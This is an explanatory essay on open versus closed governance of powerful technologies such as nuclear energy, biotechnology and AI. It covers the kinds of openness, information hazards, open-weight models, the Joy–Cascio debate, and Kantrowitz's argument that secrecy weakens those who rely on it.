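# Open versus closed governance of powerful technologies, and the argument that the future should be open

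## What does openness mean for a powerful technology?

Open versus closed governance is a dispute over who should understand, hold and control technologies that could transform or endanger the world. The dispute has arisen over nuclear energy, the engineering of viruses, strong encryption and artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters of openness want researchers to publish what they know, ordinary users to have the technology themselves, or citizens to have a say in what happens to it, and some want all three. Supporters of closed governance want to limit certain knowledge and machines to a few holders, usually a company or a state, because enemies and criminals can also use anything that is available to everyone.

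The argument for openness is older than AI. In *The Weapon of Openness*, Arthur Kantrowitz (1989), an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, recalled how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill that living with nuclear weapons would require more openness, and failed completely. In the summer of 2026, Washington debated banning AI models that anyone can download and decided against it, according to *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Bohr and the defenders of downloadable AI both argued for openness, but they meant different things by it.

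### Three practices under one name

Disclosure means publishing knowledge about a technology, such as results, methods or flaws. Open release means letting anyone obtain, use and modify the technology itself. Open governance means letting the public, or bodies that answer to it, see and contest decisions about the technology. In closed development, a company or state keeps both the technology and the decisions to itself.

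Openness can mean very different things for the same technology. Suppose a laboratory has built a tabletop machine that makes DNA. A user types in a genetic sequence and a day later takes out the finished strand, which can be as long as the whole genome of a virus. Vaccine makers badly want the machine, and a terrorist might want it too.

A laboratory could disclose how its technology works without sharing the technology or control over it. Its chemists could publish the reaction, the error rates and two years of failed attempts for any graduate student to read. But the laboratory could still use patents and a locked door to keep the machine to itself, and its directors could decide in private whose orders to fill.

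The laboratory can also release the machine openly without disclosure or open governance. Its directors could give one to anyone who asks, with permission to open the case and rebuild what is inside, but publish nothing. The new owners wouldn't know why the chemistry works or what went wrong in the safety tests, and nobody outside the laboratory would have had a say before it shipped the first thousand machines.

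In a third version, the laboratory keeps the machine and the chemistry to itself but opens its decisions to outsiders. A public authority reads the order book, holds hearings on which sequences the laboratory may make, and can stop the work. Neighbours and rival scientists can object and get an answer. None of them could build a machine from what they learn in the process.

In practice, open governance requires some disclosure, because an authority can hardly judge a safety plan without learning something about the chemistry. Kantrowitz's essay offers a way to decide how much by defining openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions". This is a definition of open governance, and it excludes information that citizens don't need for those decisions. Kantrowitz did not object to keeping submarine positions secret. On Reagan's planned missile shield,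 Kantrowitz argued that the military should guard the design of any particular decoy warhead, but that basic research on whether a defence can tell decoys from warheads should be public, because much of the argument over the shield depended on it.

The definition assumes that people who have the information can also act on it. Kantrowitz could assume this because he was writing about a democracy, in an essay arguing that secrecy weakens the countries that rely on it. The assumption often fails for a private company. If people can read everything but can't change anything, they have only disclosure, so open governance must also include the power to contest decisions.

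### Openness by degrees

Each practice is also a matter of degree. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016) listed several things an AI developer can be open about: source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities (what its systems can do now and may do soon) and the organisation's goals. Openness is "not a binary variable, but a vector with multiple dimensions", meaning a list of quantities that can vary independently. At the time, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were presenting their latest work at conferences and sometimes releasing the code. Bostrom rated such leading developers as highly but not maximally open. A laboratory could go further by installing webcams and microphones and letting outsiders listen to its management meetings.

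Most of the items on this list are matters of disclosure. Publishing source code is also partly open release, since a working program is the technology, or a large part of it. Openness about goals belongs mainly to open governance. Openness about capabilities falls between disclosure and open governance, because test results are knowledge that a government also needs before it can decide whether to step in.

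These kinds of openness are worth separating because Bostrom judged them differently. He considered openness about safety techniques plainly good, provided it does not give away too much else, and openness about goals and governance structures generally welcome. He thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects. For science and source code, his judgment depended on timing, because sharing them late could make a race to build the most advanced systems closer. Bostrom called these conclusions tentative, and they rest on first principles rather than data.

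Krakovna (2016) drew a still finer distinction in *Clopen AI*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology. A developer might publish the code that specifies a system's goal but withhold the code that makes the system good at achieving it. Outsiders could then check the goal without being able to build the system. The idea does not apply neatly to today's language models, because nobody writes their values in a few lines of code, but it shows that a developer can choose which parts of its code to publish.

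### Dual use and information hazards

A technology is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. *Openness and Security*, a talk by MIT's president, notes that research that might produce a more virulent disease could also lead to new cures, and that the satellite signal that guides a family on holiday can also guide a weapon. In a 1989 essay, Kantrowitz listed AI alongside genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Kantrowitz predicted that health and profit would drive such fields forward, and wrote that each had possible military uses on the scale of nuclear weapons.

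Dual use is mainly a problem when a developer can't release a technology's beneficial uses without its harmful ones. Some harmful applications can be withheld separately, such as the code for autonomous weapons, which Bostrom had never heard anyone call for publishing. But basic AI research looks for general ways of learning that work across many tasks, and the harmful tasks can't be separated from the rest. The DNA machine has the same problem, because the steps that assemble a vaccine strain also assemble the pathogen.

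An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes several ways true information can do harm, and the invented laboratory could run into at least three of them. Posting the genome of a lethal virus would be a data hazard, because the details themselves are dangerous. News that a tabletop machine can write a whole viral genome would be an idea hazard, because rivals would learn that this is possible, which may be all the help a competent team needs. If experts at a public hearing ranked the worst sequences anyone could order, that would be an attention hazard, because the ranking would save an attacker the search even if every sequence were already in the library.

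Open governance has its own information hazards, even when the laboratory shares neither its machine nor its method. Concealment is risky too, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is worth having, and books sell better after a ban. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Thatcher tried to suppress it.

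Bostrom deliberately leaves open how common or serious the harms in his catalogue are compared with the benefits of knowledge. Calling something an information hazard therefore does not by itself show that anyone should keep it secret.

### What a downloaded AI model is

For most technologies, knowing how to build something is far from having it. Someone with the blueprint of a nuclear bomb still needs a factory and plutonium. With AI, the gap can shrink to almost nothing, because the expensive part, the trained model, is a file that can be copied.

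A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a very long calculation. The program cuts a text into small pieces, turns them into numbers and runs these through many rounds of arithmetic to compute a probability for every piece that could come next. The architecture fixes the order of the steps, and the weights are the numbers used in them, billions in a large model. The weights start out more or less random, so the output is gibberish. During training, the developer feeds in enormous amounts of text and each wrong prediction leads to a small correction of the weights, until they hold what the model has learned. Training can take a data centre months, but the finished weights can be copied as quickly as any other large file.

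Most people never work with a model's weights directly. They type into a web page, which sends the text to the company's servers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model by the hidden procedure that follows, which may alter the input, pass it through one or several models, and rework the output before returning it. The company can record the exchange, refuse the request, replace the model overnight, or close the account.

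An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Users can see every probability the model produces, not just a finished reply, without going through a company. In July 2026, *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It* (Jasser, 2026) described Jasser asking the app of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The app declined to answer. Jasser could not tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter in the app, because the developer, Moonshot, was still running K3 only on its own servers and had promised the weights for later that month. With the weights, a tester can question the model directly.

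A hospital that downloads a model can also train it further on its own records without sending them to anyone, and pays only for hardware and electricity. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) lists such control among the main attractions of open weights. But users can also remove any safeguards the developer trained in. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that this takes little money or effort, and that a developer cannot recall the copies after release. Licence terms are a weak substitute for safeguards. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military users allegedly worked with them anyway.

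### Why open-weight is usually not open source

Newspapers and companies often call downloadable models "open source", a term that has a stricter meaning in software. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has long maintained the software definition, published one for AI in 2024. Under that definition, anybody may use, study, modify and share an open source AI system without asking permission. To make this possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

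The Open Source Initiative does not require an open source AI system to share all its training data. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* give medical records as an example of data that the law forbids sharing, and accept a detailed description instead. Jasser and others want a stricter rule that requires the data to be public too. The table lists three of the labels that *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) sorts by completeness, and adds closed models.

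| Label | What outsiders get | What the developer may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Replies from the company's servers | Weights, code and data |
| Open-weight model | Weights and the code to run them | Training data, and often the training code |
| Open source AI (Open Source Initiative) | Weights, all code, a detailed account of the data | Data it cannot legally share |
| Fully open source AI | All of the above and the training data | Nothing needed to rebuild the system |

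Few well-known models get past the second row. Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the required account of the data. The ten points that Mozilla prints beside this count are from the older software definition, while the data requirement is from the definition for AI. Meeting the requirement is possible, as a Swiss public consortium released a national model with weights, data and training code. A permissive licence is not enough, because even with permission, people cannot study materials that the developer has never supplied.

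Missing training data matters most to people who want to know why a model behaves as it does. Researchers working with Olmo, a model that the American institute Ai2 released with its full training data, inserted new facts into that data and watched the model memorise and forget them. Nobody can run that experiment with the weights alone. A teacher who found a gap in K3's history lessons also couldn't tell from the weights whether the events were never in the training data or someone had removed them.

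Open release is a poor guide to disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen AI companies out of 100 on how much they tell the public about their data, computing power, testing and users. The average was just under 41. Among companies whose main model is open, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more influential, averaged 30. Writer, which is not among the open developers, was in the top group. Some of the spread arises because companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not prepare reports, but Meta did and its score still fell by half in a year.

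Letting the public download an AI model doesn't give them a say in whether the developer should have released it. Someone who wants AI to be open may want the training data published, the model weights released, or inspectors allowed into the developer's offices, and can consistently favour any one of these while opposing the others. The same holds for a virus laboratory or a weapons programme. It is therefore more useful to ask which kind of openness is desirable, for which technology, and when.

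## Why should the future be open?

In April 2000 *Wired*, a magazine that had published enthusiastic coverage of digital technology for most of a decade, printed a long warning about where the technology was heading. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) argued that some knowledge was too dangerous to pursue. Its author, Bill Joy, had created the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and was chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems. The futurist Jamais Cascio debated Joy that same month, largely agreeing about the danger but proposing openness as the remedy.

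### Knowledge as a weapon

Joy argued that the weapons of the twentieth century had been hard to build because a nuclear bomb took rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons usually took a large programme. Joy expected genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines molecule by molecule) to need neither big facilities nor rare materials, so a small group or even one person could do what had once taken a state. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," Joy wrote, and called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction.

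The damage could also grow without further help, because engineered organisms, molecular machines and robots might all copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Joy recalled a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a plague. He remarked that it was lucky the Unabomber had been a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist.

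Joy considered defences and rejected them. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested protecting the living world with tiny machines that would act as an immune system and attack dangerous replicators. Joy objected that the system might turn on the living world itself. More generally, Joy thought defences would come too late and that developing them would be about as dangerous as the original threat. In a later talk, *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, Joy added that doing one bad thing is much easier than defending against all possible ones. The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower risk* quotes the same talk: "We can't fight at a million-to-one disadvantage."

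That left what Joy called relinquishment, or limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally. These weapons were hard to create but would then be easy to copy, so inventing them would have armed America's enemies.

Relinquishment rules out disclosure and open release for the technologies it covers, but it requires much open governance. Inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden work from ordinary commercial research, in laboratories and on computer networks. Companies would have to show inspectors what they now keep secret, and scientists would have to report colleagues. Joy expected strong resistance to this loss of privacy, and said the arrangement could not work without transparency.

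### Five premises for openness

Cascio set out the alternative in an essay for the last issue of the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, which never appeared. According to a note by Cascio that Fernhout (2009), in *No Time for the Singularity*, copied to a mailing list, the first draft dates from November 2002. The issue was about the singularity, a supposed point after which technology changes so fast that people living before it could not understand the lives of people living after it. Some enthusiasts thought this was inevitable and some opponents wanted to forbid it. Cascio (2004), in *Open the Future*, accused both camps of forgetting that people can choose. The argument for choosing openness has five premises:

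1. **Restriction drives work out of sight.** Attempts to control a powerful technology push it into secretive government agencies, political movements and global corporations. Cascio named the National Security Agency, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and the seed company Monsanto.
2. **People who mean harm will get the technology anyway.** Even moderately sophisticated groups can do advanced work, and no country will hold back if a rival might gain a decisive lead.
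3. **Knowledge that makes a technology dangerous also makes defence possible.** If an attacker needs only information, so does much of the defence, and knowledge grows faster as more people share it.
4. **Many examiners find flaws faster than a few.** Millions of people could look for dangerous errors in new technologies, where a company or an agency has only its own staff.
5. **Openness checks power.** Companies find it harder to build a monopoly, or to hide what a technology will do, when anyone can read the plans. The decisions that serve everyone best are those in which everyone has a part.

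Cascio concedes that terrorists and dictators will use open information to make weapons, but argues that they already manage this under secrecy and that openness would add millions of informed defenders. The strength of this reply depends mostly on how many attackers restriction stops. If it stops none, openness adds no attackers, and even a slight improvement in defence is worth having. But if it stops half of those who would attack, the new defenders have to make up for all the attackers whom openness lets in.

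### Software and the air monitors

Cascio's main evidence came from software. He thought that letting anyone read open source code made it harder to attack than the code of companies whose programmers worry about market share, liability and trade secrets. Keeping code secret does not stop viruses, but it leaves ordinary users at the mercy of the few who understand the flaws, and lets a company deny that the flaws exist. Publishing the code might help "a few minor sociopaths" write new viruses, but many more people could then find and repair the weaknesses.

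An essay in Fortune (2026) applies the same comparison to AI, and describes how opponents of open software once insisted that computers were safe only if their code stayed hidden. GNU/Linux, an operating system with public code, now runs most of the internet, which is good evidence that a published design can be safe to rely on. But software is unusually easy to fix, because a repair is just text and can reach millions of machines in a day. By contrast, even after someone works out how to stop a new virus in humans, people still have to test, manufacture and administer a vaccine.

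Cascio tried to extend the argument to biology. In early 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it was adapting its air-quality stations to detect some of the germs a terrorist might release. Analysing the samples took so much computing power that the agency could run only a limited number of monitors and look for a limited range of germs. Cascio proposed sending the data to millions of home computers instead, modelled on Folding@Home, a project in which tens of thousands of volunteers lent spare computing time to protein-folding research. The home computers would confirm an alarm quickly. Any biologist with spare time could then download the data and start on a countermeasure, while government laboratories carried on as before.

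This is a good argument for disclosure in an emergency, but it gives little support to open release. Most of the volunteers would only lend a processor and would not examine anything, and none would receive the germ or the means to make it. The attacker could also download the data and learn which releases the monitors had caught.

Cascio's practical first steps were also more modest than the essay's conclusion. Cascio wanted governments to lift the limits they placed on academic publication after the attacks of September 2001, and to use open source software, especially in voting machines. They would also put publicly funded research in the public domain and cut back copyright and other intellectual property rights. The critical step, for Cascio, was for the people developing powerful technologies to open their research to the public. A government could do most of this without giving anyone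 a dangerous machine, although lifting limits on publication could create information hazards of the kind Bostrom described.

### Oversight and adaptation

Other critics of Joy rejected relinquishment without concluding that everything should be open. One of them, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, had set off Joy's worries in 1998 by predicting that people would merge with robots. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that the dangers were real and defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. But he argued that giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology would mean giving up its cures as well, and would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise to themselves.

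Kurzweil preferred to give up only narrow, specific capabilities. Engineers could agree never to build a machine that can reproduce in the natural environment, or could make every self-replicating machine fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server, so that a stray one could not multiply. Regulators, professional ethics, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance would address the remaining risks. Kurzweil thus shared Cascio's premise that bans drive work out of sight, yet still proposed a secure server and more surveillance. That premise supports rejecting broad bans, but the case for openness also depends on the other premises.

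Kurzweil also chose computer viruses as a test case. He estimated, without giving a source, that the damage they did was much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and networks. To the objection that computer viruses do not kill people, he replied that this is why so many people write them and why the response is so relaxed, and that society would try much harder against something lethal. That may be true, but experience matters as well as effort. Defenders have learned from thousands of computer viruses that did limited harm, and a sufficiently deadly pathogen might not give them a second try.

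In *Don't Count Society Out*, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid (2001) thought that Joy had left society out. They called this tunnel vision, in which a forecaster follows one technology forward in a straight line and ignores everything around it. In 1940 a physicist at Caltech predicted that uranium would heat and light people's homes, and that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power their cars. As late as 1974, experts expected about 4,000 American nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but the country ended up with around 100 because of cost, protest, regulation and rival industries.

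Genetically modified crops were the more recent example. In the late 1990s both supporters and opponents thought their spread could not be stopped. Within a few years European regulators, Indian protesters and Asian boycotts had slowed it. The company behind StarLink, a modified maize, earned less than $1 million from licensing it, then faced costs of hundreds of millions after it got into other crops. Brown and Duguid argued that new institutions could slow dangerous technologies in the same way. Laboratories monitor one another, and the networks that spread a computer virus also spread the fix. Overestimating a threat is also dangerous, because frightened governments may treat civil liberties as dispensable.

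Brown and Duguid's examples are better evidence for open governance than for open release. Protesters and regulators held back modified crops because they could see what companies were selling and had ways to object, and none of them needed to know how to engineer a plant. This kind of pressure works best on a company that could lose customers, and a sect making a weapon in a rented building has no customers. Brown and Duguid accepted that people might do savage things with the new technologies, though they doubted that anyone could destroy humanity.

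Some predictions on each side have not held up so far. Brown and Duguid expected machines to go without a child's command of language for a long time, and AI has proved them wrong. Their view of nanotechnology has held up better than Joy's. Pethokoukis, in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, notes that self-replicating molecular machines are still science fiction. But he also suggests that the American government's nanotechnology programme may have avoided them partly because of fears like Joy's. If so, people acted on such warnings and helped to prevent what Joy predicted, as Brown and Duguid had hoped.

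### Open source as a condition

In *I support it only if it's open source*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a narrower case for openness. He notes that many people distrust treatments that would lengthen life or improve a child's genes because they expect the rich to get them first and keep them to themselves. These people usually have to choose between supporting and opposing a technology, and Buterin suggests that they support it only if its makers open-source it.

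The condition is meant to change who benefits. Anyone in any country could produce an open treatment, and prices could fall, since much of a drug's price goes to recovering development costs and only a little to making each dose. People in poorer countries could learn to make treatments and produce them themselves instead of waiting for donations. Outsiders could check for hidden side effects, especially if the developers also published how they made their choices. The owner of an open source car could keep it running after its maker went bankrupt and verify that it wasn't spying on its passengers. Buterin grants that the condition might slow progress by closing off some ways to make money.

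Unlike Cascio, Buterin makes large exceptions for weapons, superintelligent AI, and gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities such as spreading more easily. Giving everybody nuclear weapons would end nuclear inequality but probably kill billions of people. Buterin doubts that the trustworthy gatekeepers usually proposed for such technologies exist. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons but kept working with anthrax, smallpox and plague. Even honest national gatekeepers would have little reason to treat other countries fairly. Buterin says it may be better not to develop a technology at all if it seems safe only when access is tightly restricted.

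Buterin therefore sides with Joy on a short list of technologies and with Cascio on most of the rest. The list is hard to draw up because much research has dual uses. Work on extending life, for example, may also teach someone how to kill. Buterin points out that "open source" need not mean "free for all". In geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, scientists could publish their methods while laws and treaties restricted who may use them. That works because other countries would soon notice if somebody diverted a river. It would work much less well for a virus in a private laboratory or a program on a private computer, because nobody is watching them.

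Buterin also values the rule because it is simple. People can more easily understand and rally around a promise that everything happens in the open than judge an elaborate institution. But this requires them to agree on what counts as open source, and they disagree about that for AI.

### What evidence could settle

Most of Cascio's case consists of claims about how the world works, and each of them could turn out to be false.

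| Claim of fact | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Restriction drives work out of sight | Restricted or abandoned technologies that nobody went on to develop in secret |
| People who mean harm get the technology anyway | Groups that wanted a restricted technology and failed for lack of knowledge or tools |
| Knowledge also makes defence possible | Published methods of attack that still have no workable defence years later |
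| Many examiners find flaws faster | Serious flaws that last as long in open designs as in closed ones |
| Openness checks power | Organisations that publish their plans or release their technology and still do as they please |

The replies to Joy already contain some of this evidence, and it is mixed. In Joy's example of biological weapons, the United States gave them up, which counts against the claim about secrecy, but the Soviet Union only said that it had, which supports the claim. Researchers may have steered away from nanotechnology without a secret programme taking over, though the field may also have been too difficult for anyone. Each claim may hold for some technologies and not others. If defence beats attack in software but not in biology, a general rule in favour of openness would be wrong even though Cascio was right about the best-known example.

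The last premise combines a factual claim, that openness makes abuses of power harder, with a claim about who has the right to decide, that everyone ought to have a part in decisions that will change everyone's life. Cascio made the second claim most directly in a 2007 talk at a conference on the singularity, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published. He said it would be deeply unethical to transform the world without including those affected, and that "we are all stakeholders in the future". This claim can't be refuted by counting software flaws. Someone who rejects it has to argue that expertise, urgency or the risk of catastrophe gives a smaller group a better right to decide. Joy did not reject it, and wished that collective values could determine humanity's course.

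### From a say to a copy

In the 2007 talk, Cascio asked at minimum for a wider conversation, so that the few hundred people in the room would not settle the future by themselves. Cascio preferred to "open source" the singularity, with millions of people examining and helping to write the software. The wider conversation is a form of open governance, while open-sourcing the software is mostly open release. In the earlier essay, Cascio does not separate the two, arguing at length for broad access to tools and knowledge and then concluding that the best way to reach good decisions is to "let us all decide".

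But people can decide about a technology without each having a copy. Voters can close a nuclear power station even though none of them owns a reactor. Open release can even take a decision away from the public, because once anyone can download a dangerous tool, a majority that wants to restrict it has few ways to do so.

Writers on AI often confuse shared control of the technology with open access to it. Kurzweil (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, calls better institutions the most important way to keep AI safe, then ends by asking for a broad distribution of AI's powers so that its effects reflect the values of humanity as a whole. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects that a handful of companies decide who can work on the most advanced systems and how much of the technology everyone else may see. That objection could lead to public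 oversight of those companies as easily as to the release of their models. The word "open" adds to the confusion. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, describe AI openness as a question about who controls AI, who benefits from it and who bears responsibility when it fails. Making a model downloadable could improve the answer to one of these while making another worse.

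One argument would connect the two demands. If governments and companies will never let the public have a real say, then holding the technology may be the only way for people to get one. Buterin's distrust of gatekeepers comes close to this argument, and so does Cascio's remark that when a process is secret and its goal is power, the public is the victim. The argument needs evidence that secretive institutions serve the public badly, and that handing out the technology would leave people with more power over what happens to them.

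## Does secrecy weaken those who use it?

In *The Weapon of Openness*, Kantrowitz argued that in a long peacetime rivalry, secrecy about technology weakens a democracy more than it hinders the democracy's adversaries. Defenders of secrecy usually admit that it harms the public in some ways, but argue that it makes the country safer. If Kantrowitz was right, it makes the country less safe, and even a government that cared only about military strength would have reason to publish more.

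Openness also strengthens a country's rivals, who can read whatever it publishes. Kantrowitz, following Bohr, thought that a democracy still gains more from its own openness than its rivals do. He did not extend this to war itself, where he considered secrecy and surprise essential.

Kantrowitz had worked on weapons research himself. In the 1950s, American engineers needed a nose cone that would keep a missile's warhead from burning up as it fell back through the atmosphere. According to *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, a profile in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, he solved the problem with shock tubes, cannon-like devices that blasted model nose cones with gas at up to 12,000 degrees. He also warned readers about his own bias. Scientists are rewarded for publishing, so they tend to favour openness, while people in secret organisations gain status from access to deeper secrets.

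### What a secret project loses

Kantrowitz started from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances by trial and the elimination of error. A trial needs someone with an unexpected idea and someone willing to listen. Superiors in a hierarchy are seldom willing, so an inventor usually has to persuade people outside it first. In a secret project, the inventor isn't allowed to talk to those people, and an outsider with a good idea may not know the project exists.

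Kantrowitz divided errors into "ordinary" ones, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, and "cherished" ones, which powerful people have reasons to protect. A wrong figure in a table is usually an ordinary error, while a flaw in a radar's basic design is a cherished one if a general has promised Congress that the radar will work. In open science, critics attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals. In a secret project, critics need allies inside the organisation, and the stronger faction tends to win, although everyone still uses scientific language.

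Money makes secrecy more damaging to those who use it. The head of a disputed government programme always needs supporters, and a technical decision may determine whether contracts go to Ohio or Texas. Admitting a weakness may lead to a budget cut. The leaders of a public programme have to consider criticism from scientists who get none of the money, but when the work is secret, most people who know enough to object also have something to lose by objecting.

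Kantrowitz expected these losses to be largest for ambitious projects, the kind governments most want to keep secret. Engineers can plan a small improvement because they need little new knowledge and expect no serious mistakes, but a large advance depends on inventions and corrections that nobody can schedule.

Secrecy also lets people conceal waste and wrongdoing. A 1982 order by President Reagan barred officials from classifying information to hide crimes, inefficiency or mistakes, to spare anyone embarrassment, or to hold back competitors. Kantrowitz took the list as a short guide to how officials abuse secrecy, and remarked that it "orders criminals not to conceal their crimes". The list shows that its drafters expected abuse, but not how often it happened.

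*Security Classification of Information* describes officials who claim to know something that would settle an argument but refuse on security grounds to share it, so voters and most of Congress have to take it on trust. One example is the needless secrecy about fallout from nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s. Kantrowitz thought public debate then became a media contest between rival authorities, in which nobody could tell scientific claims from political ones.

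### Why secrecy might work in an emergency

"Corruption is a progressive disease," Kantrowitz wrote. An employee sees a colleague hide a failure by marking it secret and get away with it, and then does the same. As more people do it, the rules become harder to enforce and the habit spreads faster.

The corruption that secrecy brings takes time to spread through an organisation. When a government founds a new body in a crisis, the recruits may still refuse to tolerate colleagues who use secrecy to advance themselves or to defeat a rival agency, so secrecy can be effective for a few years. Kantrowitz was convinced that the Second World War would have gone quite differently if the United States had entered it with a mature secrecy system and its corruption. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, fits this account, since it was new and drew many of its scientists from universities.

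The exception also makes the theory harder to refute, because short-term success and long-term failure are both consistent with it. Organisations that have kept secrets for decades would be a better test, but Kantrowitz examined few of them. His broadest evidence was that during the industrial revolution technology developed fastest in western Europe and America, where there was most openness, and that Gorbachev was then trying to open up the Soviet Union. But western countries also had markets, independent courts and cheap coal, and he did not try to separate their effects from that of openness. He told Reason that he still wanted to learn the history of secrecy "so I could better make the case for openness".

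### A growing cost or a level one

Secrecy could do all this damage and still be worth having. Suppose that secrecy about a weapons programme brings 10 units of benefit a year, while lost criticism and hidden waste do 4 units of harm. If the harm stays at 4, the government should keep the programme secret for as long as the benefit lasts. If the harm starts at 4 and rises by 1 every year, it equals the benefit in the seventh year, and by the end of the thirteenth year secrecy has produced no net gain. Kantrowitz's argument depends on the harm growing over time. If it stays constant, he has shown only that secrecy does some harm, which its defenders already accept.

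Secrecy doesn't obviously weaken organisations more the longer they use it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, has done secret work for decades, and so have the Pentagon's research agency and the large defence contractors. Their achievements in the 1980s don't look dramatically worse than those in the 1950s. The NSA probably knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, years before outside researchers published it, and by then it was no longer a new organisation.

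This comparison is weak evidence too. Budgets may have grown fast enough to hide a decline, and the same people might have done even better in the open. Outsiders also see only the failures that leak and the successes that an agency chooses to reveal. Politicians have trouble judging secrecy too, because its benefits come early and are easy to point to, while its losses build up slowly where few people are allowed to look. An agency could therefore keep its good reputation long after it stopped deserving it. Still, anyone who claims that secret institutions decay should be able to show some that did, and Kantrowitz's essay does not trace a single institution's decline.

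### Open research beside secret work

Kantrowitz proposed that the government, alongside its secret work, fund cheap, unclassified academic research on the science behind public decisions such as Reagan's missile shield. The researchers would have no connection with the secret programmes, so their choice of topics could not reveal any secrets.

Kantrowitz's model was cryptography. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the NSA, had objected to open research on codes by a handful of mathematicians around the world. He feared they might alert other countries that their codes were insecure, or invent codes that even the NSA could not break. Kantrowitz argued that if a few outsiders could find weaknesses that other countries' secret agencies had missed, they could also find those the NSA had missed and warn Americans that their own codes were weak. In both world wars, the Germans had kept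 using codes that the British had already broken.

It is plausible that secrecy weakened the NSA, but the agency may have been so far ahead that outsiders would only have rediscovered what it knew. Publication would then have helped mainly foreign governments. The NSA's probable lead in differential cryptanalysis suggests that it was sometimes that far ahead. But Inman's fear of unbreakable codes makes sense only if outsiders could sometimes get ahead of the agency.

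Kantrowitz also tried out open criticism on a small scale. He had long campaigned for a "Science Court", in which experts on opposite sides of a public controversy would cross-examine each other about the facts. In May 1985, four scientists, including Richard Garwin, one of the missile shield's best-informed critics, met at Dartmouth to do this for the shield. They agreed on much of the technology and narrowed the rest of the dispute to specific questions. Nobody ran the same exercise behind closed doors for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the agreement came from holding it in public.

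### Companies that keep secrets

Private companies look like a counterexample to the claim that secrecy weakens those who use it. If secrecy corrupts a weapons office, it should also corrupt a carmaker. Yet most companies keep their products secret until launch, and many do well for decades.

Kantrowitz did not discuss this question, but one phrase in his essay hints at an answer. He asked how far the public could trust insiders about operations "not subject to public scrutiny or to free marketplace control". A carmaker can hide a bad gearbox from the press but not from its customers, and it loses money if they go to a competitor. A missile, however, may stand in its silo for thirty years without anyone learning whether it would have worked.

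This answer saves the theory by narrowing it. The damage would come from a lack of outside tests, and secrecy would matter because it usually removes them. A secret project with realistic trials, competing teams and independent inspectors might then avoid much of the decay. A company could still suffer the same decay wherever its customers can't judge what they are getting, as with a drug whose side effects take twenty years to appear.

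### What restrictions do to later research

Reason's *The Secrecy Charade*, another Cold War argument, accepted that the Soviet Union was buying and stealing advanced Western technology. It proposed using openness to develop new technology faster than the Soviets could follow. That works only if openness speeds up a country's own research more than it speeds up the copying. Economists have measured part of the effect on research by studying cases in which a restriction ended suddenly for some discoveries but not for others.

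In one such case, the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of engineering mice. Onco mice are prone to cancer, and the Cre-lox method lets researchers switch off a gene in a chosen tissue. Academics needed costly licences and had to report their progress to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health persuaded the company to relax these terms. Researchers then only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

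Scientists who use a strain of mouse normally cite the paper that first described it. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) tracked citations to 2,171 such papers. The agreements affected 130 of them, and most of the others described mice made with a third method, whose patent the owner did not enforce. Once there had been time to publish new work, yearly citations to the affected papers rose by 30% relative to the rest. Citations from senior authors who had never cited the strain before rose by 38%, while the 13% rise among earlier users was too uncertain to count as a real change. The number of keywords new to research on a strain rose by 26%.

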